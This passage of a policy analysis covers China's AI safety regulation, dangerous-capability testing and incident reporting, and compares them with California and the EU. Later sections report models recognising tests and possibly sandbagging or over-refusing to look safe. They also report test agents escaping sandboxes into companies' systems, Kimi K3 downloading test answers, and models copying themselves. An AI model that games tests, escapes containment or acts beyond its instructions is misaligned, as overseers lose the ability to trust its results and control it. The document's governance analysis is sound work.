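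Open-weight models are an especially large gap in China because so many of its leading developers publish their weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on the threat Chinese AI poses to the United States, counts at least seven that release highly capable systems this way. The duty to file falls on whoever offers a service to the public, such as a start-up that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights. Uploading the weights to a website isn't clearly such a service. Zhang and colleagues mention an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes open-source exemptions as one of six pillars of China's AI rules.

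Most large developers also run their own chatbot, so the CAC usually has a file on some version of the model. But that version has filters on questions and answers that the downloadable one lacks. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a small number of harmful training examples can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse requests, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. A 95% refusal rate at filing is therefore weak evidence of what people can do with the weights.

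### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The broadest Chinese tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops models. It uses a framework it wrote with Concordia AI in 2025 and updated in July 2026. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warning signs that a developer should add protections, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risks. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

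The laboratory's testers consider where someone would use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which ability would make the harm possible. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the first results, which covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research (AI developing AI without human control), deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the lower yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone for self-replication and deception.

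Those results are from July 2025, which is old for this field. In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It used harder cyberattack scenarios, examined how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested measures to reduce the risks. The update covered five areas but left out biological and chemical risks, where a missed warning could do the most harm.

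### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs the closest thing in China to a monitoring system for dangerous capabilities. It tests models from many developers on the same benchmarks and tracks the results over time. Its first report, summarised in its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered the third quarter of 2025 and 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well it resists misuse, and both feed into a risk index. Over a year, the highest index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

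The capability scores behind the cyberattack figure rose quickly:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Top score a year earlier | Top score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer questions on knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (exploitation) | Exploit flaws in software | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solve hacking exercises | 25.0 | 40.0 |

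In biology, four models beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, and two beat them at planning cloning experiments. Safeguards lagged far behind these abilities, and on one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. These figures mix Chinese and foreign models, so they don't show how many had passed the CAC's check, but a high refusal rate on political questions doesn't guarantee a high one on pathogens. The index for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology.

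The trend later got worse. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that protections against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, a few weeks after it launched a second version of the platform, its headline was that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". New methods may account for part of the increase.

That update was close to a public early warning, but there is no sign that any Chinese agency issued an alert in response. The monitor also covers models that developers have already released. For an open-weight model, a warning after release is too late to stop the model from spreading, although it can still help defenders.

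### Tests by the industry ministry's think tank

CAICT has run a safety benchmark since 2024. The first version included questions on whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, according to the ChinAI newsletter issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Later published updates were narrower, and the one for early 2025 covered only hallucination.

In November 2025, CAICT published one set of results that came close to measuring a dangerous capability. It tested 15 models that write code, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two as high risk. Zhang and colleagues report that one measure was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code out of a model. This is a better test than a quiz on hacking because it comes closer to measuring how much a model helps a beginner. AI Safety in China noted that most of the models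 lacked adequate protection against this kind of misuse.

In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Companies register to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The first published results covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would run the rest and publish the results.

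In July, Chinese authorities also began building a state-led safety benchmark for large models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The concerns Chen names are data leaks and hallucinations.

### What companies test and publish

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, has not published capability tests of its own, though some of its member institutions run tests. In July 2025 it convened a meeting where companies renewed voluntary safety commitments.

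Seventeen companies had made the original commitments in December 2024, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised safety assessments before release and attacks by their own testers throughout a model's life. The 2025 version adds a promise to better assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five more companies signed, but DeepSeek, a signatory in 2024, was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

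Outsiders can rarely check whether companies keep these promises. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, and the result was available by launch in only nine of those, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests without publishing them, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025 when it tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills. The count also includes every release since 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, so it understates what companies have done recently for their strongest models.

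Alibaba published a detailed account of its safety work in April 2025, including an internal platform for simulated attacks. Concordia AI found that the account focused on compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* similarly concluded a year later that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. If so, companies will test for whatever the filing process covers, which is a good reason to change its requirements.

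Poor safety practice also occurs outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave three companies failing grades: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

### Do the results reach a regulator?

| Source of results | Who normally sees them | Duty to tell a regulator about a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Filing assessment | The company and the CAC | None; the tests don't cover it |
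| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Anyone, after publication | None known |
| Concordia AI's monitor | Anyone, after publication | None known |
| CAICT's benchmark | CAICT and the company; the public sees anonymised results | None known |
| Companies' private tests | The company | None, unless another rule happens to apply |

CAICT is the most likely informal channel, since its staff know each company's scores and work under the industry ministry. But that ministry doesn't run the filing system, and anonymous results don't help the CAC or anyone else act against a particular model.

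The standards committee TC260 also links someone who knows how to test for dangerous capabilities with people from several of the bodies that would need the results. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. His deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which runs one of the national vulnerability databases. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents, companion chatbots, data security and the grading of AI applications, but no standard for testing dangerous capabilities.

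### A proposal to put capability tests into the filing

In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to close the gap. They revised and retitled their paper, originally called *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, for a conference in June 2026.

The paper defines an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, on a par with the worst grade in China's plan for natural disasters. It focuses on models that help someone build a weapon of mass destruction and AI systems that evade their developer's control. Chinese emergency law has four phases, and the first two, prevention and monitoring, have to be in place before anything happens. The paper compares its aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

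To fill those two phases, they choose the "frontier safety policy", a document in which a developer commits in advance to test its models for dangerous capabilities, names the levels of ability that would be dangerous, and states what it will do at each. Twelve companies worldwide had published one by December 2025. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish theirs, but were not among the twelve.

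The policy fits the prevention phase because it sets the thresholds and countermeasures early. Regular testing against the thresholds fits the monitoring phase. The paper compares this monitoring with China's earthquake service, which watches for tremors to warn people before the worst shaking arrives.

The last step in the proposal is to make all this compulsory through the filing system, where companies already submit documents and test results. The documents would have to include a safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the protections planned for each. The tests would have to cover dangerous capabilities, and a company might have to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's whole suite and report the results. The CAC would not approve a model without both the policy and the test results. Alternatively, the legislature could write these requirements into a future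 AI law.

This proposal needs no new agency, since companies already submit filings and the CAC already reads them. The tests exist, and a Chinese state-backed institute wrote many of them, so officials wouldn't have to import a foreign standard. TC260 also named the same dangers in its 2024 text.

By late 2026, the idea of detecting dangerous capabilities before they cause harm had support close to the regulator. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* is a November 2026 report from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. It calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT, although the report does not represent their employers' positions. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social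 Sciences want a future AI law to require monitoring, early warning and emergency response for the "extreme safety risks" of the underlying models.

The paper's weakest point is its evidence that the authorities already have catastrophes in mind. It relies on the national emergency plan, which lists AI safety alongside earthquakes and epidemics. That is a lot to infer from one item in a long list, especially since Asia Society found regulators in 2026 still concentrating on information security and content. The proposal would still be useful, but the CAC may be less eager to adopt it than the paper suggests.

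The filing system also limits what the proposal can catch. A capability test at filing would come after training and perhaps months of internal use. It would not cover models that companies never offer to the public, or open weights unless the CAC extended the filing duty to publishing them. Zhang and colleagues want regular tests throughout development, which would help with the delay, but officials would still see the results only at filing. To get an earlier warning, the CAC would need to make companies start reporting during training, perhaps once a model has used a certain amount of computing power, or whenever a test result crosses a threshold.

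### What would crossing a threshold trigger?

Suppose a developer finds, a month before launch, that its new model can guide a beginner through most of the work of growing a dangerous virus. At present, the filing test would check that the chatbot refuses such requests, and if it did, the launch could go ahead. Under the proposal, the developer's finding would cross a threshold in its own policy, so it would have to apply the protections it had promised, such as stronger filters or access for approved customers only. The CAC would also see the finding in the file. If the protections fell short, the developer would delay the launch.

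These measures all assume that the company keeps control of the model. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), adapted the Shanghai thresholds for open weights. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Decision on open weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Release in stages, or only to vetted researchers, or run the model as a hosted service while weighing publication |
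| Red | Suspend or postpone the release |

Filters and identity checks can keep a hosted model in the yellow zone, but neither can be enforced once a model's weights are published. The framework therefore treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Testers should also judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do with more training. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can recall it, and the only remaining measures are those outside the model.

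Z.AI has already acted on this kind of reasoning. It released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, citing dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities serve defenders and attackers. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access to the hosted version, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer delaying open weights because of what a model could do. The company designed the process itself, and public accounts include no role for a regulator.

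The proposal gives less detail on what the state would do with a warning, which would help only if it reached people who can strengthen a defence. If a model became much better at finding software flaws, CNCERT could urge operators to fix theirs faster, and perhaps arrange early access for defenders. For a biological danger, health officials could tell companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. Tse and colleagues include both kinds of defence in what they call societal resilience, and argue that the acceptable threshold depends on it. By that logic, the same model could be safe to publish a year later, once the defences had improved.

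### Who would decide?

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether companies should set their own thresholds, as they do under a 2025 California law, or whether the government should. Both approaches have problems. A company that sets its own threshold can place it just above what its next model can do. Voluntary promises also weaken under competition. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

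Government thresholds would be harder to weaken, but the CAC's expertise is in content, and a fixed number could be wrong within months. Benchmark scores are also a rough guide to real danger. Four models beat experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols in 2025, but someone would have to judge whether that "lowers barriers" to making a biological weapon. Uplift studies, which compare how far people get with and without the model, would give the best evidence, but they are slow, and for dangerous biology they have to use harmless substitutes.

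Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical claim to the role, but it develops models itself, wrote the red lines and supplies the chair of the standards group, so it would be judging competitors, and sometimes its own work, by its own rules. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have suggested a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI, bringing together industry, safety experts and regulators. A body like that could test models from every developer and advise the CAC, which would keep the legal power to refuse a filing. I think this division of labour is the most promising, provided the law also sets a deadline for the CAC to act. Without one, the centre could produce reports that nobody has to answer.

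### If a model knows it is being tested

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In June 2026 a laboratory called Neo Research reported that Chinese models' ability to recognise tests had risen within months from near zero to close to that of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) also names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

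A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but it may also change its behaviour in ways that hide risk. It might refuse harmful requests more strictly than it would in ordinary use, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are, or deliberately do badly on a hacking exercise, which makes it look less capable. Either could keep the model below a threshold it ought to cross, and the CAC would then receive a file that showed no problem.

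The current filing test is probably easy to recognise because it consists of many short questions on well-known forbidden topics. This matters less for content than for dangerous capabilities, because users soon expose bad answers, but someone who got help with a biological weapon would keep quiet.

Testers can partly solve this problem by training the model further on the dangerous task or editing its weights, then measuring what it can do, as Tse and colleagues recommend. This removes learned refusals and makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. Tse and colleagues also want testers to have full access to a model's weights and internal workings, and want developers to disclose whether their safety monitoring covers a model's whole chain of reasoning or only its final answer. A company could do this testing itself, but a regulator who wanted to verify it before release would need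 the weights, which the filing standard doesn't require companies to provide.

Extra training is less useful against loss of control. It can show that a model is able to copy itself to another machine, but not whether it would try to when it believed nobody was watching. To find that out, testers need scenarios that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, and records of its behaviour in real use. Until they have both, it would be sensible for the CAC to treat a bad result as a warning and a good one as weak evidence of safety, because a threshold system that cleared every model with a low score would be most likely to wrongly clear the models that worry TC260 most.

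## What would happen if an AI system escaped control?

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself risky because the model may escape the test. This happened several times in the summer of 2026, with American models and a Chinese one. No developer has reported being unable to stop its system, so these were not full losses of control. But these incidents give a better idea of what Chinese officials would face than TC260's older warnings about machines seeking power.

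### The American escapes

OpenAI disclosed the first case in July. During a cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got onto the internet, entered some of Hugging Face's systems and reached internal data and service credentials, according to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that several Claude models had been able to reach the internet because a third-party test environment was misconfigured. In one case, a model read an organisation's live database and uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where other programmers could have downloaded it. Meta reported a similar escape in August.

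Within weeks, 29 members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests, and 22 asked Anthropic what it had done since its models entered three companies' systems, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (罗, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese case was milder. In early August, Frontier Security, an American company, said it had been testing the cybersecurity skills of Kimi K3, the newest model from the Beijing developer Moonshot. The company used Inspect, a free testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. The test environment should have kept the model off the internet, but Kimi K3 found a gap and downloaded the test answers from a public website, without breaking into anyone's systems.

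The Straits Times described this as an escape from the British institute's sandbox, though the institute did not run the test. The institute's spokesperson called Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and blamed how the company had set up the tool. Frontier Security replied that it had kept the default settings.

That dispute is mostly about who left the gap, but people also disagreed about what the model's behaviour meant. Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, argued that Kimi K3 lacks the guardrails of other advanced models. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the company thinks this is worse than it looks, because the American models were unreleased or had deliberately lowered safeguards, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3. Wang Tiezhen, who used to run Hugging Face's work with Asia-Pacific developers, told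 National Business Daily that the model had used an existing opening and had not attacked anything. Wang's description fits the facts better than the Chinese headlines about a "jailbreak". Still, a regulator can't put much trust in the test scores of a model that cheats when it can.

Before the August escape, Moonshot had warned in its technical report on Kimi K3, published on 27 July, that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat. In early experiments, agents' unexpected actions had repeatedly crashed or frozen the systems they ran on, so the team moved them into more strongly isolated environments. Moonshot disclosed these near misses without any duty to do so. It declined to comment on the August escape.

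No Chinese agency is known to have commented on it either. The government did issue a statement about Kimi K3 that summer, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, but that was to reject American accusations that Moonshot had built the model by distilling American ones. TC260 may have had the case in mind in September when it wrote that some models had broken out of their test environments, though it named none.

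*Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-written entry on the episode in the OECD's public incident monitor, notes that no direct harm occurred but that such behaviour could plausibly lead to harm. China has no known public register of this kind.

### Three cases under Chinese rules

The three invented cases below are based on these events. In each, the answer depends on rules written for hacked networks and leaked data.

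| | Agent enters another firm during a test | Test shows that a model can copy itself | Open-weight model used in attacks abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The victim's, if the damage is large enough; the developer's is unclear | None with a deadline or a fine | None, unless the attacker used the developer's own service |
| Deadline | Usually four hours after the victim notices | None | None |
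| Grade | Depends on the victim's losses | None | None |
| Who can order a shutdown | The developer, or officials under the Cybersecurity Law | The developer; officials can demand fixes if they find out | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Still undefined | Whether the developer must tell the victim | Which result counts as a warning sign | Whether the developer must help foreign victims |

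### An agent breaks into another firm

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen is testing how well its new agent can break into computers. The test environment has an opening to the internet, and on Tuesday night the agent uses it to enter a freight company's servers and copy the records of 1.3 million customers. The developer's engineers do not read the logs until Thursday.

The stolen records make this a relatively major incident, so somebody should report it to the provincial CAC within four hours. The freight company is the obvious candidate because the damage is to its data, but it doesn't know about the intrusion. Its four hours start when it discovers the intrusion, and a careful intruder may leave few traces.

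The developer does know about the intrusion, but its own network has not been damaged. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) notes that the CAC's measures apply to network operators. The measures do not clearly cover an incident that an operator causes on someone else's network, though a regulator could argue that they do. If they don't, the developer has no duty to report, and the reporting period never begins for the company that was attacked because it doesn't know about the intrusion.

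Other rules may fill part of the gap. Operators must report suspected crimes to the police, although the Chinese offence of breaking into computer systems requires intent, and nobody at the developer intended the break-in. A cautious lawyer would advise reporting it anyway, because the developer would appear to have hidden it if the freight company found out later. If the victim were a factory, the industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents might also apply. The plan treats illegally obtaining data as an incident if it harms someone's lawful rights, and it puts the ministry's own cybersecurity leading group in charge. Officials would then have to work out whether the CAC or the ministry was leading the response.

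The incident's grade depends on whom the agent reached. If it had reached 300,000 customer records, the incident would be graded general and would not have to be reported to the CAC. If it had entered a power company and disrupted its control systems, the one-hour rule would apply and the severity would depend on how many minutes of service were lost. How far the agent had strayed from its instructions would not affect the grade or the reporting requirement in any of these cases.

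The developer can easily stop the test by ending the run. If the developer refused, officials could use the Cybersecurity Law, which lets them require an operator to take technical and "other necessary" measures after an incident to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading. Those measures would probably include switching off an agent, though there is no known case of officials using this power on a model.

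Ending the run does not undo what the agent has already done. A malicious package like the one in the Anthropic case stays in the repository until somebody deletes it. Chinese officials can order a Chinese repository to remove it, but they can only ask a foreign one. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to pause other copies of the agent that customers were already using, even though they would have the same fault.

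Anthropic found its cases only by searching old test runs. Because the Chinese deadlines start at discovery, a developer that never reviews its logs may be better off than one that does.

### A model that can copy itself

At a second company, testers check whether a new model can copy itself to another server and start running there, and find that it can. They run the entire test on machines set aside for the purpose and delete the copy afterwards.

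The CAC's measures don't apply because they grade incidents by harm, and none has occurred. The duty under the Emergency Response Law to report abnormal signs might apply, but it has no deadline in hours and no fine for a near miss. The company may therefore lawfully record the result and carry on. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own findings on self-replication in 2025, and no public official response is known.

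A model that copies itself when testers instruct it to has shown an ability. It is much more worrying if the model does so unprompted, during some other task, because that suggests a tendency to act outside its instructions. Chinese reporting rules treat the two cases alike because neither has damaged anything.

China's colour-coded warnings would suit this case better than its severity grades, because officials base the warnings on expected harm rather than harm already done. In principle, they could issue a blue or yellow warning about a model that copies itself. But nobody has published criteria for using either colour for AI, and the local governments receiving the warning would have no AI emergency plan to activate.

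If officials learned of the result, they would have some power to act. Under the Cybersecurity Law, provincial or higher authorities that find a "relatively large" security risk on a network can summon the head of the company, which must then remove the hazard. A regulator could argue that a server holding a self-copying model is such a risk, but the company could reply that the network was secure and only the model was unusual. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend the development of dangerous systems would settle that argument, but it isn't law.

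### An open-weight model used abroad

The third case is the easiest to imagine. On 23 July, days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British institute and its American counterpart released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

In the main exercise, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model in this field, and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.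 The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

There is no known Chinese equivalent of this assessment. Before Kimi K3's weights went online, official warnings about its hacking abilities were available only from the British or American government.

If a criminal group outside China downloaded such a model and used it against small hospitals in Southeast Asia, no Chinese company would have to report the attack, and no deadline or grade would apply. The developer's own network would be undamaged, and the CAC's measures, in China Law Library's translation, cover networks in China. According to DLA Piper's summary, the damage must also affect "the nation, society, and economy", which presumably means China's. If the group had used the developer's own chatbot, the 2023 rules on generative AI would probably require the developer to cut off the account and report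 the misuse, provided the service was open to the public in China. A hospital in Guangxi would have to report a serious attack, but the official report form has no field for the model used.

Nobody can order a shutdown of the downloaded copies. Chinese officials could tell domestic websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them, but this would mostly affect law-abiding users. The remaining options are to defend against attacks and to pursue criminal investigations in the countries where the attackers operate.

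A foreign investigation might need the developer's help, for instance to identify the model involved from an attacker's traces. The Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, and no public procedure is known for getting that approval in urgent AI cases.

Open weights also help people respond to an incident. The Straits Times reports that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse what had happened, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work. This may well be the unnamed incident that Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC described in November as a success for a Chinese model.

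### Near misses in California and the European Union

China is not unusual in leaving out near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and compared the criteria with existing law. It found that under both California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, and the EU AI Act, developers in most cases have to report an incident only if it has caused harm. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, adds deadlines and procedures.

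| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice | China's 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Reportable if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this | Mostly not reportable; partial exception for fundamental rights | Not reportable |
| Internal use | Large developers regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments | Signatories assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including development | No separate duty |
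| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 1 to 4 hours |

A Californian company with the self-copying model would probably not have to report the copying as an incident, because the testers were checking whether the model could do it. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not count either, because nobody was injured, unless the model had also deceived its developer. But a Californian official would at least receive summaries of what a large developer thinks its unreleased models could do inside the company. No Chinese official has a right to receive such information regularly. China's short reporting deadlines do not make up for this, because they only speed up reports that somebody already has to make.

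Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies should always have to report three events, whatever the harm so far: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and the developer losing control of a model. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, which countries must notify of even a single case of smallpox. The reasoning fits all three invented cases, because in each the developer may see the danger while the damage happens out of its sight.

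A list of criteria would miss some incidents. When the researchers applied their own criteria to an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, the result was "discard". Adopting a list would still be easy for China, since its health officials already work with the WHO version and the CAC could make the change by amending its measures.

### What a response would need

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines government preparations. According to the paper, governments need to detect a loss of control, escalate it to people who can act, and contain it.

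In China as elsewhere, detecting a loss of control depends mainly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards with few outside checks. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Somani and colleagues also want governments to track computing resources and protect employees who raise concerns. An engineer in China could report concerns to the CAC's 12387 hotline, but the CAC did not design it for cases where the employer has broken no reporting rule.

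The RAND study found no clear thresholds anywhere for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. China already has emergency grades and a chain of command, an advantage over many countries. But by the time an escaped system had done enough damage to reach the top grade, it might have spread far beyond the machines where it started.

Containment is the hardest part. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, especially if the AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, such as groups of agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow, from cases where a system deliberately resists. Accidents call for circuit breakers installed in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. A system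 that resists calls for increasingly strong measures against the computing, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to run.

He sorts these measures into three classes:

| Class | Measures against an accident | Measures against a system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, controls on computing | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, international action |
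| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power or production, despite terrible side effects |

TC260's advice on circuit breakers and one-click control belongs in class 0. China has no public AI-specific plan for classes 1 and 2, but some general powers would help. For example, the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major threat to public order, if the State Council approves. Officials designed that power to deal with unrest, and it would be a blunt way to contain an escaped AI system.

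Gruetzemacher adds a step that emergency planners might easily skip. After containing the system, responders have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or the danger will return. An AI system that resists might leave dormant copies on other devices. Nobody has tried any of this on a real case, and his framework covers only catastrophes. But the step also matters in smaller incidents, since a company that restores a service without knowing why the model escaped will not keep it contained for long.

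### Would central authority help?

Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia argues that China's central authority over infrastructure and business may make it better able than the United States to respond to an AI disaster, according to The News International. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

Both can be right, since Su is talking about power and Wang about preparation. Su's case is strongest for containment. The Chinese state owns the power grid and the main telecoms companies, and large cloud providers seldom refuse a request from the authorities. Officials in Beijing could probably cut off a data centre within hours and deal with compensation later. An American administration would need a legal basis, and the company might go to court.

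But the authorities can use their power only once senior officials know what is happening. In January 2020 they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, almost overnight, but a few weeks earlier local police had reprimanded a doctor there for warning colleagues about the new virus. An AI laboratory manager in Hangzhou with an alarming test result would face a similar choice about whether to speak up, and would have little to gain by doing so.

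Within a few weeks in 2026, three leading American companies let models get out of tests and into other people's systems. But the companies disclosed the incidents, and legislators demanded answers within weeks. It is hard to know whether Chinese laboratories had fewer escapes or only disclosed fewer.

Wang's argument is therefore stronger for now. The advantage Su describes is real, but it would appear late, once an emergency was big enough for Beijing to take over. The three hypothetical cases all start small, inside a company, and in two of them the Chinese state might never learn of the problem. China could gain the most from its central authority by using some of it before an emergency, for instance to make developers report escapes and to rehearse with cloud companies how they would cut off a system that was still running.

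### Telling other countries

An escaped AI system could be on servers in several countries within minutes. The Shenzhen agent could as easily have entered the systems of a freight company in Rotterdam. The CAC's reporting chain ends with Chinese authorities and does not require developers or officials to warn foreign governments.

China has offered to cooperate in general terms. On 17 July, in the week the Hugging Face intrusion became news, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promoted the new World AI Cooperation Organisation (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). Chatham House complained that Washington and Beijing had spent that week arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the important news was what a model had done. The foreign ministry's briefing the same day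 presented the speech as four points on global governance (外交部, 2026). The NDRC's action plan that month went further, proposing shared threat information and joint emergency response. None of these proposals is known to specify which events a government must report to others, or how fast.

At UN forums, Chinese diplomats have mostly addressed subjects related to AI escaping control, rather than escape itself. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, spoke at a UN dialogue on AI and human development in Xi'an on 27 August (Sun, 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*). In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged caution with military AI so that governments would not misread each other's intentions. An escaped agent that broke into a foreign defence network could cause such a misreading, which is a good reason for governments to have a channel for explaining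 that an intrusion was accidental.

A separate Chatham House study of governance after crises recommends preparing such channels in advance. It suggests that the UN's digital technology office write procedures for cross-border AI incidents, which would not need a treaty. It also suggests that governments draft agreements now and keep them ready. The precedent for drafting early is a US-led text on cutting the use of certain refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The study also recommends back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

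The same study proposes starting international response teams among allied countries, whose AI safety institutes already trust each other. That is practical, but it would probably leave out China, whose open-weight models run on computers all over the world. Ordinary computer emergency teams may be the better route at first. Thailand's team passed on the Chinese warnings about OpenClaw within days, and an AI agent that has broken into a server would look to these teams like any other intruder.

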